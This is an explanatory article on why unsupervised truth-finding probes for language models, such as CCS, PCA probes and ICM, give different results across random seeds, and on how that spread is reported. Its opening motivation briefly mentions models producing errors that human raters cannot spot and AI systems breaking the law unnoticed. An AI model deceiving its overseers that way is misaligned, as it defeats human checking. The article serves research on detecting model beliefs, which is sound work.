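# Seed variance and run-to-run instability of unsupervised truth-finding methods

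## What the methods search for and what counts as a run

Unsupervised truth-finding methods try to identify which statements a language model treats as true, without using labelled examples. A language model is a neural network that learns a good deal about the world by learning to predict text. Some of the methods fit a small classifier to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a statement. Others search for a set of true/false labels that are coherent according to the model's own predictions. Nearly all of them make random choices, and the same method can give quite different results on the same data when those choices change.

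Unsupervised methods avoid labels because labels come from people. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot spot. People also cannot label questions whose answers they cannot check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of catching AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. It adds that where no labels exist, a method that has failed gives no sign of it.

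In practice, researchers test the methods on questions with known answers and report accuracy. Accuracy is only a proxy for how well a method recovers the model's beliefs, since a method that correctly recovered a mistaken belief would be marked wrong. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, see an advantage in unsupervised training because it does not assume that the model's truth-values agree with human ones.

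### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These are its activations, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

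$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}(x)$ stands for the activations on text $x$ (after an adjustment described below), $\theta$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other.

With labels, finding such a direction is routine. Without them the method needs some other handle, and contrast pairs supply it. A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each of two opposite answers appended. An example from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, is:

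- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

Knowing that exactly one of these is right requires no knowledge of cats. The experimenter feeds both texts to the model and records the activations, usually at the last token.

The two texts differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. The difference in final word is probably much larger in the activations, so a naive search would find it immediately. To remove this difference, the experimenter averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. To illustrate the effect, suppose each text's activations consist of two numbers, the first representing the final word and the second representing truth.

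| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" average is (5, 0) and the "No" average is (−5, 0), so subtracting each from its own group removes the effect of the final word and leaves the truth signal. Real activations don't have such simple coordinates. The method also depends on "Yes" being correct for some questions and "No" for others. If "Yes" were correct for every question, the "Yes" average would include the truth signal, and subtraction would remove it in this toy example. Most implementations also rescale the activations, which Burns and colleagues consider less essential.

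### What CCS rewards

CCS, or contrast-consistent search, trains a linear probe on these adjusted pairs. Write $x^+$ for the "Yes" text and $x^-$ for the "No" text. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is an average over all $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big)$$

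The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe can also make it zero without learning anything, by outputting 0.5 for every text. The confidence term penalizes this solution because it shrinks as the smaller of the two probabilities approaches zero. By itself, the confidence term could be minimized by outputting zero for every text. With the consistency term written first, the loss is 0 + 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, 0 + 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 + 0 for outputs of 0 and 0.

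The confidence term as first published has a small flaw because it rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the square of the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which treats 0 and 1 alike. Schouten and Bloem use the same corrected form.

They also found that the confidence term has an effect beyond its intended purpose of ruling out the all-0.5 solution. When they removed the term and ruled out that solution another way, accuracy on a set of Amazon reviews fell from 93% to 64%. With the confidence term alone, and no consistency term, accuracy was 94%. They argue that a linear probe gives confident answers when the activations spread widely along its direction, so the term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. CCS therefore rewards salience, how strongly a feature shows in the activations, as well as consistency.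 This helps on easy datasets where truth is the most salient contrast, which is presumably why this effect went unnoticed.

The PCA probe takes the difference between the two adjusted activations in each pair and, instead of minimizing the loss, uses the direction along which those differences vary most (their first principal component). It then splits the scores along that direction at zero. Burns and colleagues introduced it alongside CCS under the name CRC-TPC. Across their ten datasets and the five models they averaged over, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

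*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches directly for a set of true/false labels instead of fitting a probe. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The search starts from a few randomly labelled examples and adds or revises labels one at a time.

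### Which end is "true"

A CCS probe that classifies every statement correctly has exactly the same loss as its inverse, which calls every true statement false and every false one true. The inverse replaces each output $p$ with $1-p$, which changes neither the consistency term nor the corrected confidence term. The PCA probe has the same ambiguity because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

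Researchers usually use the labels to decide which way round to read the predictions. Burns and colleagues score them both ways and keep the higher accuracy, and Wen and colleagues followed this practice when running CCS as a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues call the step truth-disambiguation. Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. This choice adds a small amount of supervision to a method presented as needing none, and it can only raise the reported score.

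Burns and colleagues sketched a way to fix the sign without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that this joined statement falls into is therefore the false one. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate conjunctions, but their own evaluations do not rely on it. ICM is less exposed to the sign problem because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which have a meaning for the model, and because a rule that two answers cannot both be true is not preserved when the words are swapped.

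### What changes from one run to the next

A run is one complete execution of a method with its own random choices, and a seed is the number that fixes those choices so that anyone can repeat them. For CCS, the main random choice is the probe's starting weights. Training adjusts these weights to lower the loss, and the final weights can depend on the starting ones. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS from 50 seeds in each experiment, and Schouten and Bloem used 30. For each CCS score they published, Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

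The order of the examples can also make runs differ. Order doesn't matter when CCS computes its loss on the whole training set at every step, as in Farquhar and colleagues' setup, but it does for methods that take examples a few at a time. The effect can be large. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained image classifiers from identical pretrained weights, so that only the batching of the training data varied between runs. In the two configurations that generalised best, one or two seeds out of five did substantially worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar test sets. Order also matters for ICM, which draws its examples one at a time, and the labels it starts from, typically eight, are another source of randomness.

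The experimenter also makes choices that a new seed leaves alone:

- **The prompt**, meaning the wording wrapped around each question. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 wordings per dataset.
- **The layer.** Farquhar and colleagues read layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues used whichever layer gave CCS its best performance on an unmodified set of maths problems.
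- **The token.** Schouten and Bloem compared the answer word itself with the full stop after it.

These choices are not random, but without labels there is often no principled way to make them, and to the user, a bad result caused by the prompt looks much like one caused by the seed.

### Three ways a run can end

A run can end at truth or at a distractor, another feature that satisfies the objective equally well. Farquhar and colleagues planted distractors, for instance by adding a line with the opinion of a character called Alice to each film review. A probe that tracks whether the appended answer matches Alice's opinion gives confident, opposite outputs for the two halves of every pair, so its loss can be as low as that of a probe that tracks whether it matches the review.

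A run can also end at a degenerate solution, which does acceptably on the objective but carries no information. The typical case for ICM is the same label on every item, and for a linear probe it is an output of 0.5 on every input. Schouten and Bloem describe two ways a probe can reach this solution (leaving aside the constant $b$). The weights can shrink to zero, or the weight vector can be perpendicular to all the training activations. Such a perpendicular direction always exists when the dataset has fewer texts than the activations have dimensions.

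Accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures. On a balanced dataset, a degenerate probe and a probe that tracks a distractor unrelated to truth both score 50%. A probe that tracks a distractor correlated with truth scores above 50% and can be mistaken for a mediocre truth probe. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this by scoring each probe against both the correct answers and the planted feature. This works only when the experimenter knows which distractor to look for.

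### Why the average misleads

Most papers summarise their runs with a mean and a standard deviation. If half of a method's runs reach 100% accuracy and the other half reach 50%, the summary is 75 ± 25. This looks like a middling method with some noise, although no run scored near 75%. A method that scores 75% on every run would have the same mean but behave very differently in practice.

There are signs of this in published results. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem report a CCS accuracy of 71 ± 14 at the answer token. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a minimum of 49, a median of 86 and a maximum of 90 over 30 seeds. The median is 15 points above the mean, which suggests that most runs did well and a group of failures lowered the average. This comparison needs some care because the two sets of figures cannot summarise identical scores.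 For another dataset, the mean in one set is below the minimum in the other.

The pattern also appears outside truth probes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from hundreds of seeds on tasks such as adding long numbers and found that scores often fell into two clusters. They reported the share of runs that passed a low threshold (20% accuracy) separately from the average score of those runs. On a counting task, the average across all runs fell over some ranges of model size while the average of the successful runs did not, so the decline came entirely from fewer runs succeeding.

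For truth-finding the corresponding figure is the hit rate, the share of runs that end at the intended truth feature. If $h$ is the hit rate, the mean accuracy is

$$\text{mean} = h \cdot a_{\text{hit}} + (1-h)\cdot a_{\text{miss}}$$

where $a_{\text{hit}}$ and $a_{\text{miss}}$ are the average accuracies of the runs that hit and the runs that missed. The mean folds three numbers into one. The hit rate keeps apart the one a user without labels most needs, since someone who runs the method once and cannot check the result gets a truth probe with probability $h$.

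Estimating the hit rate takes more runs than researchers often do. A method that fails on one run in five will still succeed on three out of three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where three seeds will most likely all land in the cluster of good runs, so their average will not reveal the instability. At a true hit rate of one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 7 with 50.

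The hit rate also needs a cut-off for what counts as a hit. Almost any cut-off between the clusters gives the same hit rate when scores form two well-separated clusters, but the choice is arbitrary when scores spread evenly from 50% to 90%. In that case, the full list of scores is more useful than any single number.

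## Why different random starts end at different probes

CCS training stops when no small change to the probe's weights lowers the loss further. The CCS loss has many such stopping points, so starting weights from different seeds can lead to different probes. Only some of these stopping points correspond to truth.

### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features share. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems against this assumption. Both concern the answer that CCS gives to a question $q$, which combines the probe's outputs on the two halves of the pair:

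$$\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big]$$

CCS gives one answer if this number is above 0.5 and the opposite answer otherwise.

The first theorem takes any function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It states that the probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its combined answer is $\tilde{p}(q) = h(q)$. The proof consists of putting these outputs into the loss:

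$$\text{consistency} = \big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is zero. Both terms are squares, so no probe can do better than zero. The combined answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h(q) + 1 - (1 - h(q))] = h(q)$, which completes the proof.

The proof requires only that $h$ take the values 0 and 1. Suppose $h$ is 1 when a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. The probe then outputs 1 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0 for "Are cats mammals? No". It gives the same outputs for "Are cats reptiles?" and the reverse for "Is 22+59=237?". Its outputs on every pair are confident and opposite, so its loss is as low as that of a perfect truth probe.

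A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. The second theorem covers this case. For any probe and any yes/no feature $g$, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers match $g$ on every question. To build it, leave the outputs alone wherever the original probe's answer already matches $g$, and replace each output $p$ with $1-p$ on the other questions. A pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2 becomes a pair with 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ before and after. The corrected confidence term takes the smallest of the four numbers 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and the replacement only reorders them. (The confidence term as first published would change from 0.04 to 0.01, which is why the theorem needs the correction.)

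As noted in the previous section, a probe and its complete inverse have the same loss. The second theorem extends this from reversing all the answers to reversing any subset of them. A probe for any other labelling of the same questions can therefore reach the same loss as the truth probe.

### Which features a linear probe can express

The theorems allow a probe to output anything on any text, whereas CCS trains a linear probe by gradient descent. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems show only that the arbitrary probes exist, not whether a linear probe can express them or training would reach them. The probe a run finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and they see no robust argument that any of these leads to truth.

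Activations often have thousands of dimensions, while a training set may have only a few hundred pairs. When the dimensions outnumber the texts, even a linear probe can usually reproduce almost any labelling of the training pairs. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, saw the effects of this freedom on pairs that the probe had not trained on. The loss on these pairs was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe would get by ignoring the text and always outputting 0.4. The probes often rated both halves of a new pair as true, or both as false, but their accuracy was still high because they were usually more confident about the half they had right.

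To work on new pairs, a probe needs a direction that carries its feature in general. Suppose $h$ records whether the experimenter added the word "banana" to the prompt, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The word appears in both halves of the pair, so a probe that detects it gives the same output twice, which the consistency term penalizes heavily. The theorem's probe must instead output 1 for "banana" with one appended answer and 0 for "banana" with the other, and do the reverse when the word is absent. This output is the exclusive or (XOR) of two facts, which is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe cannot compute XOR from one direction for "banana" and another for the appended answer, so it can read XOR only if the model has already computed it and stored it along a further direction.

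Samuel Marks tried to disprove the idea that models represent XORs of unrelated features, but found evidence that they do, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024). The XOR of two features is whether exactly one of them is present. The experiment used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on labelled data to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. In every case tried, probes for such combinations had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks also subtracted the average activations of negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does for "Yes" and "No". Probes could then no longer detect negation, but they could still detect the combination.

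A linear probe can therefore detect at least some of the theorem's strange features, though they seem to be faint. In Marks's data, negation lay along the direction of greatest variance and the speaker's name along the third greatest, but their combination was visible only from the sixth direction onwards. One reader who tried a similar test on another model reached at most 75% accuracy for the combination, compared with more than 90% for each feature separately.

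Within a contrast pair, whether a text is true depends on both the right answer and the appended one. CCS relies on truth being useful enough to the model to be represented strongly, unlike most other combinations of a question's properties with the appended answer. Whether a particular run then ends at truth depends on how strongly the model represents the alternatives and on where the run starts.

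### Two features and two basins

A two-dimensional example shows how the starting weights can decide the result. Let the first coordinate of the activations carry truth and the second carry a distractor, in the combined form that changes with the appended answer:

$$x^+ = (a\,t,\; b\,h), \qquad x^- = -x^+$$

Here $t$ is +1 if the "Yes" text is true and −1 if it is false, and $h$ is +1 or −1 depending on the distractor. The two are independent, so they agree on half of the questions. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how salient each feature is.

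The probe has a weight vector $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$ with a fixed length of 2 and no constant term, so only its direction can change. Its score is $\theta_1 a t + \theta_2 b h$ on a "Yes" text and the negative of that on the matching "No" text, so the two outputs always add up to one and the consistency term is zero in every direction. The loss comes entirely from the confidence term, which is $\sigma(-|\text{score}|)^2$ for each pair. This term is 0.25 when the score is 0 and shrinks quickly as the score moves away from 0.

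| Salience | Weights | Size of score when $t$ and $h$ agree | Size of score when they disagree | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | truth: (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |
| | diagonal: (1.41, 1.41) | 2.83 | 0 | 0.127 |
| | distractor: (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |
| $a=1$, $b=1.5$ | truth: (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |
| | ridge: (1.66, 1.11) | 3.33 | 0 | 0.126 |
| | distractor: (0, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.002 |

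With equal salience, the loss is about 0.014 for the truth probe and for the distractor probe, and nine times higher on the diagonal between them. On the diagonal the two features reinforce each other in half of the pairs and cancel out in the other half, where the probe outputs 0.5. Training can only go downhill, so a run that starts nearer the truth axis ends at truth and a run that starts nearer the distractor axis ends at the distractor. Each axis has its own basin, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. (Each axis also has two ends, which correspond to a probe and its inverse.)

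Raising $b$ to 1.5 makes the distractor clearly the better solution, with a loss of about 0.002. Runs can still end at truth because it remains a local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the loss. If the truth probe turns 10 degrees towards the distractor, the loss falls from 0.014 to 0.006 in the pairs where the features agree but rises from 0.014 to 0.036 in the pairs where they disagree. The average rises to 0.021, so training turns the probe back. The rise is larger than the fall because the confidence term decreases only a little for pairs that are already confident but increases a lot for pairs that move towards 0.5.

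The basins do change size. The boundary lies where the two features contribute equally to the score, $a|\theta_1| = b|\theta_2|$. If all starting directions are equally likely, the share of runs that end at truth is

$$h_{\text{toy}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

The hit rate falls from 50% when the features are equally salient to 37% when the distractor is 1.5 times as salient and 20% when it is three times as salient. The accuracy of the successful runs doesn't decline. On the same data, the PCA probe would choose the distractor every time when $b$ is greater than $a$, because it maximizes the average squared spread, which then has no local optimum at truth.

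Fixing the probe's length simplifies the arithmetic, but the basins do not depend on it. If the length is free and training takes small enough steps, the weight that contributes more to the score grows while the other shrinks, so the run stays on the side of the boundary where it started. Both losses then approach zero as the probe gets longer, as in the first theorem.

Real activations contain many features, which are rarely independent or purely two-valued, but the example shows that the loss alone can create basins, without noise in the data or a fault in the training code. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, much as in the example, a new seed changed only the starting weights, which were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. They inserted the random words "banana" and "shed" into film reviews, and many of their CCS runs classified the reviews by inserted word with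 100% accuracy, while others did not.

### What each term of the loss contributes

In the two-feature example, the consistency term cannot distinguish truth from the distractor, so the choice between them depends entirely on the confidence term. Much the same holds in real activations. The Amazon result described earlier is one of five that Schouten and Bloem obtained by removing one term at a time, using Llama-2-7b and datasets on which ordinary CCS is reliable. The table gives accuracy in percent as mean ± standard deviation across seeds.

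| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 |
| City locations | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 |

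The safeguards in the last column prevent the degenerate solution by fixing the length of the weights and removing directions along which the training activations do not vary. They do not make up for the missing confidence term on any of the datasets.

Accuracy barely varies across seeds when both terms are used, but its standard deviation rises to between 6 and 14 points without the confidence term. Removing the consistency term lowers accuracy much less, but it also makes the results depend on the seed for the film reviews and the translations. The consistency term seems to help by ruling out some directions that satisfy the confidence term.

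As described in the previous section, the confidence term pushes the probe towards high-variance directions. This matters because consistency alone is easy to satisfy. High-dimensional activations have many directions along which they hardly vary. Along any of these, the scores of both halves are close to zero, so both outputs are close to 0.5 and add up to nearly one.

Schouten and Bloem measured the pull by comparing the trained probes with the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variance in descending order. On the film reviews, probes trained with consistency alone had almost no component along the first few. Adding the confidence term increased it, and probes trained with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the very first. (Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions: it is 1 if they coincide and 0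 if they are perpendicular.)

They argue that the ideal criterion is consistency relative to variance, meaning that the two halves cancel out much more than the spread along a direction would suggest. The confidence term is an imperfect substitute because it favours high-variance directions even when the feature of interest is not among them.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, describe CCS as a similar compromise. Along a good direction, the two halves of each pair should lie far apart, and the midpoint between them should lie near zero. They wrote this as a loss of their own,

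$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the average squared difference between the two scores in a pair and $\sigma_m^2$ is the average squared sum. With $\lambda = 0$ only the separation counts, which is essentially the PCA probe, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the midpoints count. The values that best reproduced the directions found by CCS were between 0.90 and 0.99. That may seem to conflict with the ablations, since it puts most of the weight on the midpoints. But a direction with no variation has perfect midpoints for free, so even a small weight on separation can be enough to exclude it.

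The COPA dataset, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, looks like a natural version of the two-feature example. Over 30 seeds, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 51% to 68%, with a median of 55%. Schouten and Bloem ranked directions by how strongly the two halves of a pair contrast along them, and two directions stood out. The first tracked whether an answer was pleasant. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the answers "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" were at opposite ends of it. The second predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. Across their datasets, CCS was less reliable where no single direction stood out.

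### How similar the probes from different seeds are

Two runs can reach the same accuracy with quite different probes. Roger made an early comparison of the probes' directions, using ten seeds on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and GPT-J, which only predicts text. The comparison covered only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On most of these, CCS found roughly the same direction with each seed. Roger considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 already large, which is reasonable because two random directions in 1024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude.

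Fry and colleagues measured the same thing with 20 CCS probes per case, on five datasets and without Roger's restriction to easy ones. The average similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. It was between 0.84 and 0.88 for UnifiedQA and DeBERTa but only 0.53 for GPT-Neo, a model that, like GPT-J, only predicts text. Individual cases vary much more, and high similarity does not always go with high accuracy:

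| Model and dataset | Similarity between CCS probes | CCS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, IMDB film reviews | 0.99 | 93% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.97 | 52% |
| DeBERTa, AG News (topics of news articles) | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-Neo, IMDB film reviews | 0.63 | 62% |
| GPT-Neo, Amazon reviews | 0.30 | 60% |

In the second row, nearly every seed leads to the same direction, which is useless for the task. In the two-feature example, this would mean that almost all the starting points lie in one basin, and that basin isn't the one for truth. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence that the loss has one dominant solution, but it is little help in identifying what that solution is. The last row is closer to the opposite case, where training ends at many different solutions.

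### Many directions or many features

Even when different seeds give similar directions, CCS can find many other directions that are almost as accurate. Roger showed this with recursive CCS, a procedure based on an idea of Nora Belrose's. It trains a CCS probe, then a second whose direction must be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly, so at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions would each have passed as a truth direction. For UnifiedQA, with one probe trained on all the datasets together, the second round had an accuracy of 91%, against 92% for the first.

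Roger concluded that it might be hard to find out which of the 20 candidates represents the model's beliefs. Collin Burns, whose paper introduced CCS, had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so a few more bits of information (answers to yes/no questions) would be enough to pick out the right one. Choosing among 20 candidates takes between four and five bits. But Roger had also found that combinations of the candidates often work as well as the individual candidates. If each candidate can be in or out of a combination, there are $2^{20}$ possibilities, about a million, and choosing among them takes 20 bits.

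Burns liked the experiment but disagreed with this interpretation. Burns replied that the original paper had never claimed a unique direction, and that the number of functionally different classifiers is what matters. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many flat boundaries will separate them. The perpendicular directions might therefore all divide the texts in the same way.

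In another experiment, Roger used labels to compute the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, then removed that single direction from the data. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels. Removing the direction found by CCS had barely any effect. Roger inferred that one direction holds all the truth information a linear probe can use, and that CCS does not find it. Burns took the same result to suggest that there is functionally only one truth-like feature.

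It may seem puzzling that 20 perpendicular directions can each work when removing one other direction disables them all. Alex Mennen explained in the discussion how this can happen, and Roger replied with an even simpler case. Put every true statement at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), in 20 dimensions. Each coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, and the 20 coordinate axes are perpendicular to each other. Yet all the information lies along the diagonal, and removing the diagonal moves every point to zero. On this picture the 20 probes are 20 copies of one classifier. Roger's finding that untrained random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets fits it too, because a large enough gap between two clusters is visible from most angles. (Part of that figure comes from using the labels to choose each probe's orientation.)

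Accuracy figures can partly settle who is right. Two probes with accuracies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must give the same answer on at least $\alpha + \beta - 1$ of the questions. The first two rounds of recursive CCS, at 92% and 91%, must therefore agree on at least 83%. In Fry and colleagues' results for DeBERTa on film reviews, the PCA probe's direction had an average similarity of only 0.06 to the CCS probes, so they were almost perpendicular. But their accuracies were 95% and 95.5%, so they agreed on more than 90% of the reviews. Burns's explanation looks right for easy datasets.

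It does not hold everywhere. On AG News with the same model, the PCA probe scored 82.5% and CCS 50%, so they must have disagreed on at least 32.5% of the articles. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, PCA scored 78% and CCS 52% with the UnifiedQA encoder. These are clearly different classifiers, but they come from different methods. It would be more informative to know how often CCS probes from different seeds give the same answers. Fry and colleagues suggested measuring this directly, as a complement to cosine similarity.

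Two probes can also agree on test questions without having found the same feature. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because these beliefs help predict what such people write. Each set of beliefs is negation-consistent, and most match the truth on questions like whether cats are mammals. If the candidates disagreed on questions people can answer, twenty well-chosen labels could supply the twenty bits needed to choose between them. But a label supplies no bits when all the candidates agree on the question, and nobody may have labels for the questions that would separate a model's beliefs from widely held human ones.

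## How large the spread across seeds is and how it is reported

Changing the seed hardly affects the accuracy of a CCS probe on some datasets but can change it by more than 40 percentage points on others. The most complete published figures come from Schouten and Bloem, who trained CCS from 30 seeds on nine datasets, using layer 16 (of 32) of Llama-2-7b. For each dataset, they trained one set of probes on the activations at the answer word and another on the activations at the full stop after it, giving 18 cases.

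The table gives accuracy in percent, first as mean ± standard deviation and then as minimum / median / maximum. EntailmentBank is built from explanations of school science questions.

| Dataset | Answer: mean ± s.d. | Answer: min / median / max | Full stop: mean ± s.d. | Full stop: min / median / max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
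| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| City locations | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
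| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

In ten of the 18 cases the standard deviation is 2 points or less, and in the other eight it is between 6 and 16. Most of the unstable cases are in the last four rows, where the model has to relate several sentences. A method can have a small standard deviation and still fail, as CCS does with every seed on COPA at the full stop.

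The widest range is for EntailmentBank at the full stop. The median of 93% shows that about half of the probes or more were close to the best one, while the worst was at chance. The summary figures also allow a rough estimate of the hit rate. Suppose the scores form two tight clusters, with the upper one at 93%. Let $q$ be the share of runs in the lower cluster and $D$ the gap between the clusters. Then

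$$93 - qD = 82, \qquad D\sqrt{q(1-q)} = 16,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.32$ and $D \approx 34$. On this estimate about a third of the runs failed, with an average accuracy of about 59%. A researcher who tried only three seeds would have a 31% chance (0.68³) of seeing three good runs, and would then report something like 93 ± 1.

### Two summaries that disagree

Schouten and Bloem report means and ranges in separate tables, and the two tables cannot describe the same set of scores. For EntailmentBank at the answer word, the mean is 79%, which is below the minimum of 84%. For the film reviews at the full stop, the reported standard deviation is 7 points, but scores between 87% and 89% can have a standard deviation of about 1 point at most. Three other means fall outside their ranges by one point.

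The figures for SNLI at the answer word are borderline. The mean of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of its median, but here the two are 15 points apart and the standard deviation is 14. Only rounding could explain the discrepancy, and even then about half of the runs would have to score close to 86% and the other half close to 57%.

The simplest explanation is that the two tables summarise separate batches of 30 runs. This would account for the film review results, since a single run at about 49% among 30 is enough to produce a standard deviation of 7, and if one run in 30 fails on average, a second batch has a 36% chance of containing no failures. But it would not account for the EntailmentBank results. By the same two-cluster estimate, about a third of the runs in the first batch failed at the answer word, so a second batch of 30 would have less than a 1 in 10,000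 chance of containing no failures. Something besides the seeds probably differed between the tables, such as the train-test split or a training setting.

Despite these discrepancies, both tables show stable results on the easy datasets and large variation on SNLI. But the exact spread for any one unstable dataset is less certain than a figure like 79 ± 10 suggests.

### PCA and k-means vary less

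Farquhar and colleagues ran 50 seeds for each of their methods, including the PCA probe and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters by their distance to each cluster's average. On Chinchilla, at the layer used for the main results, both methods performed well and varied less across seeds than CCS did. They took this as evidence that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and that its consistency requirement adds little.

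The PCA probe is stable because there is only one direction of greatest variance (unless two directions tie), so a seed can affect only small numerical errors in computing it. The result of k-means depends on where its centres start, but if the data form two well-separated groups, most starting points lead to the same split.

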